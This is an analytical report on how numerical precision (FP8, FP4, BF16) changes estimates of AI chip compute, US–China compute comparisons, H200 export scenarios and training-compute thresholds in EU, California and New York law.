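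But the 100-fold figure applies at 116 tokens per second per user, which is near the H100s' upper limit. Per dollar, the advantage was 65-fold at that speed and 9.7-fold at 40 tokens per second. Their results and IFP's differ mostly because they cover different speeds, models and networks. NVIDIA's recent claims also vary widely. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*, the company puts Blackwell's throughput per megawatt at up to 15 times Hopper's on one model and up to 80 times on another.

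Both sides attribute little of the gap to number format. IFP assigns it a factor of 2. Patel and colleagues measured a gain of up to 65-fold when both chips used FP8, so FP4 raised their best result by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest of the gap comes from memory bandwidth and NVLink.

AIwire (2025) reports a second 30-fold figure, which has caused some confusion. In MLPerf, a GB200 rack had up to 30 times the throughput of an H200 system on the dense model Llama 3.1 405B. The rack has 72 chips and the H200 system has 8, so the gain per chip is up to about 3.3-fold.

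### Models released in 4 bits

Several of the most widely used open models now come with 4-bit weights, but that doesn't mean they run on 4-bit arithmetic:

| Model | Format of most weights as released | To use native FP4 multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | MXFP4 | round the activations to 4 bits as well |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | INT4 | convert the weights and round the activations |
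| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | MXFP4 for the experts | round the activations to 4 bits as well |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | FP8 | convert the weights and round the activations |

According to IFP, gpt-oss cannot run at Blackwell's full FP4 rate in either serving or training because it mixes formats. Its 4-bit weights still save memory, which lets the 120-billion-parameter version fit on one 80 GB chip.

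Moonshot chose INT4 for Kimi even though Blackwell has FP4 circuits. The hosting company Baseten explains that Kimi targets Hopper systems, which support neither format natively. To serve Kimi K2.5 on Blackwells, Baseten had to expand the INT4 weights to BF16 and then convert those to NVFP4, using sample data to set the scales. Kimi is widely used. Cursor, a coding tool with over a million daily users, built its Composer 2 and 2.5 models on Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, according to SemiAnalysis.

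A model's release format also doesn't determine the format hosts run it in. Patel and colleagues list several companies serving DeepSeek-R1 in FP8, typically at about 35 tokens per second per user, and report that Nebius served a DeepSeek model in FP4 at 167. Identifying the arithmetic format requires details of the host's setup that few hosts provide.

### What the closed developers use

The largest closed developers do much of the world's inference and rarely disclose its precision. In December 2025 IFP reported that companies were starting to deploy FP4 for inference but might be using only part of Blackwell's extra speed. In February 2026 Patel and colleagues wrote that top-tier labs were "all using FP4". Patel and colleagues have good contacts among compute buyers, but they give no evidence for individual labs and don't distinguish storing numbers in FP4 from multiplying in it.

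"All" can't mean all of these labs' inference, because the same article says that Anthropic's Claude Code runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, which lack fast FP4. Google's TPU v7 lacks it too. A lab may well use FP4 on its Blackwells and other formats on its other chips.

The available hardware limits how much inference can use 4-bit arithmetic. Chips with fast FP4 made up about 56% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, measured at 8 bits, and some of those were training models or running FP8. The share of inference that only stores weights in 4 bits could be far higher. Treating every Blackwell used for inference as an FP4 machine therefore gives an upper bound, while treating them all as FP8 machines probably now gives an estimate that is too low.

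### The accuracy cost

Benchmark tests from 2025 and 2026 show that 4-bit inference loses little accuracy. NVIDIA converted most of DeepSeek-R1's weights from FP8 to NVFP4 and its KV cache from BF16 to FP8, and still met MLPerf's accuracy target. On Llama 2 70B, NVIDIA's best offline rate was 13,015 tokens per second per chip at MLPerf's target of 99% of the reference score, and 12,934 at the 99.9% target, which is less than 1% slower. AMD ran the same model in MXFP4 under the rules of MLPerf's strictest division.

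Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher in FP8 than in FP4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They don't trust this result much because current models already score close to the maximum on GSM8K, and developers often tune their 4-bit conversions on popular tests of this kind. Users may therefore see larger losses on other work. SemiAnalysis planned to add harder tests, including SWE-Bench Verified, in which models try to fix real software bugs.

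Kimi should lose less quality than most models when converted to NVFP4 because of its quantisation-aware training, and Baseten expects "little to no quality loss". But INT4 and FP4 represent different sets of values, so the conversion rounds the weights a second time, adding errors that Moonshot's training did not correct for. Rounding the activations adds further errors.

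## Restating compute totals and national comparisons

Most chips with fast FP4 circuits run a mixture of 4-bit and wider formats, so neither their FP8 rate nor their FP4 rate describes their actual output. To account for precision, an analyst has to blend the two rates for each chip model and then add up the blended rates across all chips. How to blend them depends on whether the 4-bit share measures time or operations.

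### Averaging two rates

If a chip spends a share t of its time in FP4, its average rate is the ordinary weighted average:

rate = (1 − t) × R8 + t × R4

R8 and R4 are the dense rates in FP8 and FP4. If a share s of the chip's operations run in FP4, the average is the weighted harmonic mean:

rate = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ R8 + s ÷ R4)

The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. If it spends half its time in each format, its average rate is 2 times its FP8 rate. If it does half its operations in each format, the average is only 1.5 times the FP8 rate, because the slower FP8 operations take three-quarters of the time.

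| Share in FP4 | B300, share of time | B300, share of operations | B200, share of time | B200, share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.60 |

Treating a share of operations as a share of time overstates the average rate. The error is largest at a share of 50%, where the calculated rate is (1 + r)² ÷ 4r times the true rate, with r the ratio of the faster rate to the slower. For a mixture of FP4 and FP8, the overstatement is 12.5% on a B200, where r is 2, and 33% on a B300, where r is 3. For a mixture of FP4 and BF16 on a B300, r is 6 and the calculated rate is slightly more than twice the true rate.

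A company's scheduling records count hours, so they give shares of time, while a technical report that lists the format of each layer gives something closer to a share of operations. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, for example, had 84% of its linear layers in NVFP4 and 16% in BF16. If those are shares of operations, a GB300 running at its rated speeds would average about 8,300 trillion operations per second on those layers. Treating the 84% as a share of time would give 13,000 trillion, which is 56% too high.

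FP4's share of operations is its share of time multiplied by R4 and divided by the average rate. A B300 that spends a quarter of its time in FP4 does half its operations in FP4, since 0.25 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.5.

### NVIDIA's stock

By Epoch AI's count, NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 1.6 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s by October 2025. At 8 bits these come to 4.30, 4.04 and 2.37 million H100e. The formula for shares of time gives three totals:

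- everything at 8 bits: 4.30 + 4.04 + 2.37 = 10.7 million
- Blackwells in FP4 for a quarter of the time: 4.30 + 1.25 × 4.04 + 1.5 × 2.37 = 12.9 million
- Blackwells in FP4 all the time: 4.30 + 2 × 4.04 + 3 × 2.37 = 19.5 million

All totals are in multiples of the H100's 8-bit rate. The middle total is based on Blackwells spending a quarter of their time running in FP4. If a quarter of their operations ran in FP4 instead, that total would be 11.8 million.

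The October 2026 stock adds about 5.9 million B300s and 0.2 million Rubin GPUs, by the estimates given earlier:

| Time that Blackwell and Rubin chips spend in FP4 | October 2025 (million H100e) | October 2026 (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.7 | 27.4 | 2.6-fold |
| a quarter | 12.9 | 37.5 | 2.9-fold |
| half | 15.1 | 47.6 | 3.1-fold |
| all | 19.5 | 67.8 | 3.5-fold |

Moving a quarter of chip time to FP4 added 21% to the compute total in 2025. It adds 37% in 2026 because B300s now dominate the stock.

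These totals assume that chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed in FP4 as in FP8, but measurements so far suggest that they don't. In NVIDIA's 5-billion-parameter training example, the B300 ran 1.26 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, compared with a rated 3 times. If every chip that supports FP4 used it a quarter of the time and gained only that much, the October 2026 total would be 28.9 million H100e instead of 37.5 million. Inference can gain more, but totals based on rated speeds are best treated as upper limits.

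The choice of precision can also change a published share. IFP calculates that Hoppers supplied 72.5% of the computing power in xAI's Colossus data centre in June 2025, when it held 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 GB200s. That figure uses FP8 performance for both chips. If the GB200s are counted at FP4 instead, the Hopper share falls to 57%.

### World totals

Restating the world total also requires knowing the mix of chips with fast FP4. In September 2026, B300s supplied perhaps 70% of these chips' 8-bit compute. Most of the rest came from B200s, AMD's MI350 series and Rubin, whose FP4 rates are double their 8-bit rates.

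For 2025, the mix of chips can come from Epoch AI's table of quarterly spending on each chip, which also gives performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying spending by relative performance per dollar and dividing by $26,000 gives the equivalent number of H100s. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent $32.0 billion on GB300s at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, which is equivalent to 2.87 million H100s. But Epoch AI measures performance in TPP, which uses the GB300's FP4 rate. At 8 bits, the figure is a third lower, or 1.91 million.

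| Time that chips with fast FP4 spend in it | September 2025 (million H100e) | December 2025 (million H100e) | September 2026 (million H100e) | Growth, September to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.5 | 20 | 42 | 2.7-fold |
| a quarter | 17 | 23 | 52 | 3.0-fold |
| all | 23 | 33 | 82 | 3.5-fold |

According to the spending table, Blackwells sold by the end of 2025 totaled 8.7 million H100e. Extending the October count gives 8.3 million, a difference too small to affect the rounded totals.

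The last row is an upper bound, nearly double the 8-bit figure for the same hardware.

### What happens to growth rates

Counting each generation in its fastest format raises the growth rate most in the years when a new format arrives. NVIDIA's stock of H100 and later chips grew as follows:

| Measure | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rate | 3.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
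| TPP | 3.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Fastest format | 5.6-fold | 3.5-fold |

Growth slowed on every measure, but much more sharply in the last row. That row had grown faster in 2025 because Blackwells replaced chips without FP4, and B300s then replaced B200s, which have slower FP4. By late 2025 most of NVIDIA's new chips already had the higher ratio, so this extra growth was running out.

Rubin should reverse the pattern, because replacing a GB300 with a Rubin GPU multiplies 8-bit compute by 3.5 but 4-bit compute by only 2.3. Once Rubin makes up most of NVIDIA's sales, a total based on each chip's fastest format will grow more slowly than one based on FP8. The 5.6-fold growth of 2025 includes the effect of a change of format, so extrapolating it would count that change again.

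The effect on annual growth is smaller over longer periods. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Counting chips at their fastest formats raises the end-of-2025 total by about 65%. Spread over three years, that increase would raise annual growth from 3.3-fold to about 3.9-fold.

The format also matters for estimates of how much computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar across all the AI chips sold each quarter rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Refitting the trend to the same quarterly table with other measures gives very different rates:

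| Measure | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rate | 40% | 2.0 years |
| TPP, as published | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Fastest format, without AMD's FP4 | 88% | 1.1 years |

The 8-bit figure is within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66%, while the 88% figure is far above it. The interval accounts for scatter in the quarterly data but not for the choice of measure. At 8 bits, performance per dollar did not improve between the last two quarters of 2025, because the shift from GB200s to GB300s raised prices without raising FP8 speed.

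A change in how owners use their chips can look like growth in hardware. Suppose NVIDIA's chips ran only 8-bit work in October 2025 and spent a quarter of their time in FP4 a year later. At rated speeds, the total would rise 3.5-fold, from 10.7 million to 37.5 million H100e, although 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure is a reasonable measure of useful output, but an analyst should report the effects of added capacity and increased FP4 use separately, because only added capacity requires more chips.

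A measure based on performance in real workloads can grow faster still. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of inference performance. The world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Faster FP4 is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since even a total that counts every chip in its fastest format grew only about 3.5-fold over a similar period. Memory bandwidth and connections between chips also affect inference.

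### The American lead over China in IFP's estimates

The choice of format matters even more in comparisons between countries, because one country may have chips with fast FP4 while the other has none. IFP estimates that without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The lower figure counts Blackwell chips at their FP8 performance, and the higher one counts them at their FP4 performance.

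*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an earlier report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), measured compute in TPP and put the lead at 31 times. IFP calls the results consistent because 31 lies between 21 and 49.

To compare formats, IFP converts all chips into the number of B300s running FP8 that would have the same speed. A B300 counts as one at 8 bits and as three if companies can exploit FP4. The other chips gain less or nothing:

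| Chips | Multiplier when FP4 counts |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's chips, 63% of US production | 3 |
| Half of Google's TPUs, 7% of US production | probably 2 |
| All other US production, 30% | 1 |
| Huawei's chips, and Hoppers in China | 1 |
| Blackwells smuggled into China | 3 |

IFP doesn't state the multiplier for TPUs, but a value of 2 reproduces its result. The US total rises by a factor of 0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 = 2.33, and 21 × 2.33 = 49. China's total stays the same because this scenario includes no smuggled Blackwells. TPUs get a multiplier because they support INT4, and without it the high figure would be about 47.

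The same method gives a US lead of about 28, rather than 31. A B300's TPP is 1.5 times what its FP8 rate alone would give, which should raise the US total by a factor of about 1.3. Some other input must have changed between the two reports.

IFP expects the true lead to fall somewhere in the middle of its range, as companies adopt FP4 for part of their work. At rated speeds, the lead would reach the midpoint of 35 only if American companies ran FP4 half the time on every chip that IFP counts as supporting 4 bits. If they ran it a quarter of the time, the lead would be 28, or about 22 if NVIDIA's chips gained only the measured factor of 1.26 while running FP4. The 8-bit figure is therefore a better guide to present computing power than the midpoint.

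IFP also says that China will produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, which implies a lead of 50 to 100 times. This probably measures something different from the 21 to 49 range, which covers the compute each country obtains. Some American chips go to buyers in other countries.

### How H200 exports change the ratio

IFP modelled nine scenarios for exports of the H200. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells and get about 70% as much 8-bit compute for the money, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies. In some scenarios NVIDIA can't expand total production, so each chip made for China displaces some output for the United States and its allies.

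The results for unrestricted exports differ between the summary and the body:

| Part of the report | US lead with unrestricted H200 exports |
|---|---|
| Summary | 6.7 to 1.2 times |
| Body, first range | 4.0 to 1.3 times |
| Body, second range | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

The summary combines the body's two ranges into one, but its low end is 1.2, while the body's is 1.3. This mismatch appears in the web version, IFP's early PDF and the later IFP PDF that lists the four writers, so it is not a conversion error.

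The body also appears to contain two labelling errors. It gives 4.0 to 1.3 as the result if American companies use FP4 at scale, then gives 6.7 to 2.1 for the same case. Because FP4 favours the American side, 4.0 to 1.3 must be the 8-bit range. The next sentence says H200 clusters offer 20% of the B300's price-performance at FP8, but IFP gives 70% for FP8 elsewhere, so the 20% must refer to FP4.

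Comparing the two headline ranges exaggerates the effect of exports. A fall from 49 to 1.2 compares an FP4 figure with an 8-bit one. If the format is the same before and after exports, the lead falls from 21 to between 4.0 and 1.3, or from 49 to between 6.7 and 2.1.

Smuggling accounts for part of that fall. The 21 and 49 assume no smuggling, whereas the export scenarios include some smuggled Blackwells. IFP doesn't say how many in the comparison, but the number can be roughly estimated from the ratios. In the scenario with the smallest effect, counting FP4 raises the lead by a factor of 1.7, from 4.0 to 6.7, instead of 2.33. If the US mix of chips is unchanged, China's total must also have risen, by about 40%. To produce that increase, smuggled Blackwells would have to supply about a fifth of China's 8-bit compute, roughly as much as China's own chips. Without any H200s, that much smuggling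 would cut the lead from 21 to about 10.

The number format also determines how much an exported H200 counts. One million H200s are equivalent to:

| Measure | Equivalent number of GB300s |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 600,000 |
| FP8 rate | 396,000 |
| TPP | 264,000 |
| H200 in FP8, GB300 in FP4 | 132,000 |

A supporter of the exports could cite the last row to call the H200 outdated, while an opponent could cite the first to show how useful it remains for inference. IFP opposes the exports, arguing that the American advantage depends on total compute as well as on keeping the best chips at home. Using FP8 strengthens its case because it makes the H200 look closer to Blackwell and the remaining US lead look smaller. IFP also publishes the FP4 results, so readers can see the effect of choosing FP8.

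Actual policy has been tighter than the unrestricted scenarios. Exporters face the January 2026 cap on volume, and they must also show that their sales won't reduce the production capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components*. IFP included this displacement in some of its scenarios.

### A second estimate from chip sales

Epoch AI's sales data allow a separate estimate for 2025, based on where the chips' designers are located. Huawei sold about 530,000 H100e that year and Cambricon about 29,000. The spending table implies world sales of 13.7 million H100e at 8 bits, which leaves 13.2 million for American designers, about 24 times the Chinese total.

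Some of the American chips went to China, mainly H20s worth about 80,000 H100e. Moving them to the Chinese side gives a rough comparison of legal supply:

| Measure | IFP's forecast for 2026 | Sales in 2025, by designer | Sales in 2025, with H20s counted for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rate | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| TPP | 31 | 27 | 24 |
| FP4 where available | 49 | 46 | 40 |

The estimates are similar even though IFP forecast the compute each country would obtain in 2026, while the sales figures cover a different year and count every buyer outside China as American. This similarity supports the rough size of the gap at each precision, but not the exact ratios.

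The ratio between designers depends more on the estimate for Huawei than on the numerical format. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's sales, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, gives an 8-bit ratio of 20 to 27. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascend chips would raise the ratio to about 70, even if all of them were the faster 910C. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would be the right count for a study of Chinese manufacturing, but it would leave out Huawei chips with imported parts, which Chinese companies can also use.

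Epoch AI says it compiles these data to help people understand AI progress and its effects on society. Unlike IFP, it doesn't use the sales database to argue for or against exports. But its choice to count compute at 8-bit precision makes the American lead look smaller than counting in each chip's fastest format would.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, presumably at 8 bits, the measure Epoch AI uses for chip sales. If Colossus 2 held only B300s and ran them in FP4, the ratio would rise to about 43, because Horinger's Ascend chips would gain nothing from FP4. The gap between the largest sites is a poor guide to national totals, which depend on how many sites each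 country has.

### When Chinese chips gain FP4

IFP's range depends on China having no FP4 chips of its own. Huawei has announced one, the Ascend 950PR, which is rated twice as fast at FP4 as at 8-bit precision. As chips like it replace older ones, counting FP4 will raise China's total too.

The next table keeps the 8-bit lead at 21 and assumes that Chinese FP4 chips double their speed in that format. It uses IFP's shares of US production, first with B300s as NVIDIA's whole output and then with Rubin GPUs:

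| Share of Chinese output with fast FP4 | US lead in FP4, NVIDIA selling B300s | US lead in FP4, NVIDIA selling Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49 | 36 |
| half | 33 | 24 |
| all | 24 | 18 |

If all Chinese chips had fast FP4, the format would hardly matter against a US supply of B300s. Against Rubin, FP4 would reduce the American lead below 21, because nearly a third of US production would gain nothing from the format while all of China's would double. A comparison by TPP would not change, because the 950PR's TPP is 8,000 in both formats. The ratio would also have depended less on format if the US had exported a Blackwell chip such as the B30A instead of the H200, because both countries would have had FP4.

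Counting Chinese chips by their fastest format could also overstate Huawei's progress. The 950PR's 8-bit rate is about a third lower than the 910C's, but its FP4 rate is nearly 30% higher than the 910C's best rate, so the 950PR could look slower or faster than the 910C depending on the format counted. The 950PR matches the H200 when each chip is counted by its fastest format, but it is half as fast at 8 bits. IFP says Huawei does not plan to produce a chip that rivals the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest, which fits the 8-bit comparison.

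It is unclear whether China can use the extra speed. IFP reports that Huawei's chips are less reliable than American ones and that their software malfunctions more often, especially in large clusters. The 4-bit training research on Ascend chips described earlier did not measure speed. Until there is evidence of a difference, a consistent comparison would assume that both countries use FP4 for the same share of the time, and would count FP4 speed only for chips that have FP4 circuits. If all of China's output were 950PRs and FP4 were in use for a quarter of the time, the lead over B300s would be about 22, almost the same as the 8-bit figure.

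## Counting training compute when precision differs

A training run's compute is the total number of operations it performs, so in principle it doesn't depend on the speed of the chips. Governments use this total to decide which models need extra oversight, because larger runs tend to produce more capable models. Of the two common ways to estimate the total, only one requires knowing which number format the run used.

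### From the model

The model-based method needs the model's size and the amount of training data. It follows the same rule as the earlier estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra, six operations per active parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula has no term for precision. It estimates the number of operations fairly accurately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is about 6% below a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, which allowed for long training texts.

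Counts made with this method can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to precision. In a mixture-of-experts model, compute depends on the active parameters and memory on the total, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations by this formula. Using all 550 billion parameters instead of the 55 billion active ones would give 6.6 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Some software counts a multiply-and-add step as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two to match chipmakers' ratings. Mixing the conventions makes a total wrong by a factor of two.

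### From the hardware

Developers often keep the size of the model and its training data secret. An outsider who knows roughly which chips they used, and for how long, can estimate

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate has to be for the format the run used, and utilisation has to be a fraction of that same peak. The estimate depends only on their product, which is the achieved rate, so an analyst who has a measured rate, such as NVIDIA's 1,233 trillion operations per second on each GB300, can ignore the format.

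Most outside estimates have no measured rate. They assume a typical utilisation, often around 40%, and multiply it by a peak rate from a data sheet. On a B300, choosing the wrong row of the data sheet has these effects:

| Format the run used | Estimate with the BF16 peak | Estimate with the FP8 peak | Estimate with the FP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | correct | 2 times too high | 6 times too high |
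| FP8 | half the true count | correct | 3 times too high |
| FP4 | a sixth of the true count | a third of the true count | correct |

Suppose a developer trains on 4,000 GB300s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The run would total 3.1 × 10^25 operations in BF16, 6.2 × 10^25 in FP8 and 1.9 × 10^26 in FP4. Only the FP4 total is above the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

The headline number on a product page is a poor choice of peak. For a GB300, it is the sparse FP4 rating, which is eight times the dense BF16 rate. For initial screening, the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, suggests a rougher version of the method that multiplies chip-days by the peak rate and leaves out utilisation. Applied to a BF16 run at 40% utilisation, this version would give a result 15 times too high if it used the dense FP4 peak.

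Comparing the two methods catches some of these errors. Erben and colleagues plot 23 models that have both estimates, and the estimates typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. The researchers also cite earlier work that found differences of up to twofold. A sixfold error should therefore stand out, but an analyst who confuses BF16 with FP8 could easily mistake the resulting twofold gap for normal variation between the methods.

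The study's annex recommends making both a model-based and a hardware-based estimate and taking their harmonic mean. This limits the error from a peak rate that is too high, because the harmonic mean of two numbers is always less than twice the smaller one. If the model-based estimate is right and the hardware-based one is 6 times the true count, the mean is 1.7 times the true count. The method protects much less against a hardware-based estimate that is too low. If that estimate is instead a sixth of the true count, the mean is 29% of the true count.

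### One run in three formats

At 40% utilisation in BF16, a B300 with the GB version's ratings performs 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 28 million chip-hours. At the same utilisation, it would take 14 million in FP8 and 4.6 million in FP4. All three runs have the same operation count, but the BF16 run needs six times as many chip-hours as the FP4 run and costs six times as much.

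Real runs are unlikely to keep the same utilisation in every format. The table's last two columns replace that assumption with the speedups NVIDIA measured for the linear layers of its 5-billion-parameter example, 1.61 for FP8 and 2.03 for NVFP4:

| Format | Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Chip-hours at measured speedups | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 27.8 million | 27.8 million | 40% |
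| FP8 | 13.9 million | 17.3 million | 32% |
| FP4 | 4.6 million | 13.7 million | 14% |

On these figures, FP4 halves the cost of the run instead of cutting it by five-sixths. Even an analyst who knows that a run used FP4 will overstate its compute about threefold if they assume the 40% utilisation normal for BF16. Larger models should achieve more than 14% utilisation, but nobody has published enough FP4 runs to establish a typical figure.

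### Runs that mix formats

When a run changes format, the analyst has to estimate the compute for each phase using the peak rate for its format, then add up the results. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because part of it is inference. A developer might well generate answers in FP4 and update the weights in BF16.

If a million GB300-hours are divided equally between updates and generation, both at 40% utilisation, the updates take 1.8 × 10^24 operations and the generation 1.1 × 10^25, which together exceed the EU threshold. But generation is mostly decode, where chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. If generation runs at 5% utilisation, it takes only 1.4 × 10^24 operations, and the total falls to 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. The guess about utilisation therefore affects this total more than the format does.

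When training and other work share the same GPUs in different formats, utilisation logs can't separate the two. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the format with the fewest bits. They accept that this may overestimate compute because they prefer to be cautious. In their example, FP16 training runs beside FP8 inference, and the overestimate is at most twofold. With BF16 training beside FP4 inference on a B300, the overestimate could be sixfold, so a run of 1.7 × 10^24 operations would appear to reach 10^25.

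### What the legal texts count

The EU, California and New York use the total number of training operations to decide which models face extra duties. A US executive order did the same until 2025.

| Text | Threshold | Operations counted | Does it mention precision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | floating-point | no |
| European Commission guidelines on the Act | 10^25, from the Act | all | yes: it makes no difference |
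| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | no |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | no |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26 | integer or floating-point | no |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as posing systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 51*, which includes the Digital Omnibus on AI's 2026 changes, still has this threshold. Read literally, the article leaves out integer arithmetic, so a developer who trained in INT8 could argue that most of the run didn't count. This loophole is mostly theoretical, since NVIDIA has nearly removed fast INT8 from its newest chips.

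The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". Developers may use either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Assuming the wrong format for a B300 would put the estimate off by at least a factor of two, which is outside that margin.

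The guidelines define the peak rate in the hardware formula without naming a format. In one of their worked examples, a model is trained for 370,000 hours on H100s at 50% utilisation. The example uses a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, which is the H100's 16-bit peak, and the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If the developer had trained in FP8 at the same utilisation, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24. Asking developers to state the format would remove the ambiguity.

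California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, starting by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider how simple the definition is to apply, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell before training that it will cover them.

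New York changed its law more. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March, three months after the original. The amended text, on the New York State Senate website, uses California's definition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

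The amendment also removed a cost test that implicitly depended on precision. The original New York State Senate bill covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At 40% utilisation, a run of just over 10^26 operations on B300s costs more than $100 million if the price per chip-hour is above $3.60 in BF16, $7.20 in FP8 or $21.60 in FP4. IFP's rental price for a B200 works out at $4.43 an hour. If B300s cost a little more than that, the original bill would have covered the model if it was trained in BF16 but exempted it if it was trained in FP8 or FP4.

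President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register) required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The cluster threshold was a rate, so the number of chips needed to reach it depended heavily on the numerical format. It corresponds to 40,000 GB300s in BF16, 20,000 in FP8 and about 6,700 in FP4, and the order didn't specify which format to use. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

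### Counting every operation alike

The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission and Erben and colleagues all hold that an operation should count the same in any numerical format. The Forum reasons that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations. Erben and colleagues add that, given the same number of operations, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16. They cite no experiment for this, and both they and the Forum discuss formats as small as 8 bits but not 4-bit formats.

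NVIDIA's long NVFP4 runs extend the argument to 4-bit training. Ultra's reported loss gap of up to 0.4% would take about 13% more training to close, at the exchange rate between loss and training tokens used earlier. That is smaller than the error the Commission allows in any estimate. The gap may be larger for smaller models. Agrusa and colleagues found a 1.2% gap with 8 billion parameters, which would take about 45% more training to close at the same rate.

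Equal counting also does well on California's criteria because a developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Number formats, by contrast, can change during training. NVIDIA switched Ultra to BF16 partway through while trying to fix a divergence.

Changing the format does little to evade this rule. A developer who wants the most capable model under a fixed limit would choose a wider format, which would lower loss by a percent or so but make hardware several times as expensive. Redefining what counts as an operation is a more promising way to evade the rule. BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights, replaces many multiplications with additions, and Erben and colleagues suggest that its count could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16 operations per parameter and token. If the rule allowed that count, a developer could train a BitNet model with up to 38 times as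 many parameters or tokens before reaching the limit.

The 0.16 figure is poorly supported. It comes from dividing 6 by 38.3, the ratio of the energy a 16-bit model uses for arithmetic to the energy a BitNet model uses. It therefore reflects energy saved rather than operations avoided, but the study's own rule is to count the operations actually performed. A 1-bit weight still needs an addition for every token. Two of the three matrix multiplications in training use the weights, and each of these would fall from 2 operations per parameter per token to 1. The third multiplies activations by gradients and would stay at 2. The total would fall from 6 to 4, a reduction of a third.

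### Weighting operations by their bits

Another approach is to multiply each operation by its bit length, as the US export rules do for chips. No law on AI models does this, and the guidance described above rejects it.

Its best argument is practical. On many chips, halving the bits doubles the rate, so a bit-weighted count barely depends on the format, and an inspector could estimate it from chips and hours alone. The table shows how far wrong an estimate could be, at a given utilisation, if the inspector had no idea which of the three formats a run used:

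| Chip | Largest error, operations counted alike | Largest error, weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4-fold | none |
| GB300 | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Rubin | 8.8-fold | 2.2-fold |

A bit-weighted count also follows cost more closely, which would help a government that wants to regulate only developers with large budgets.

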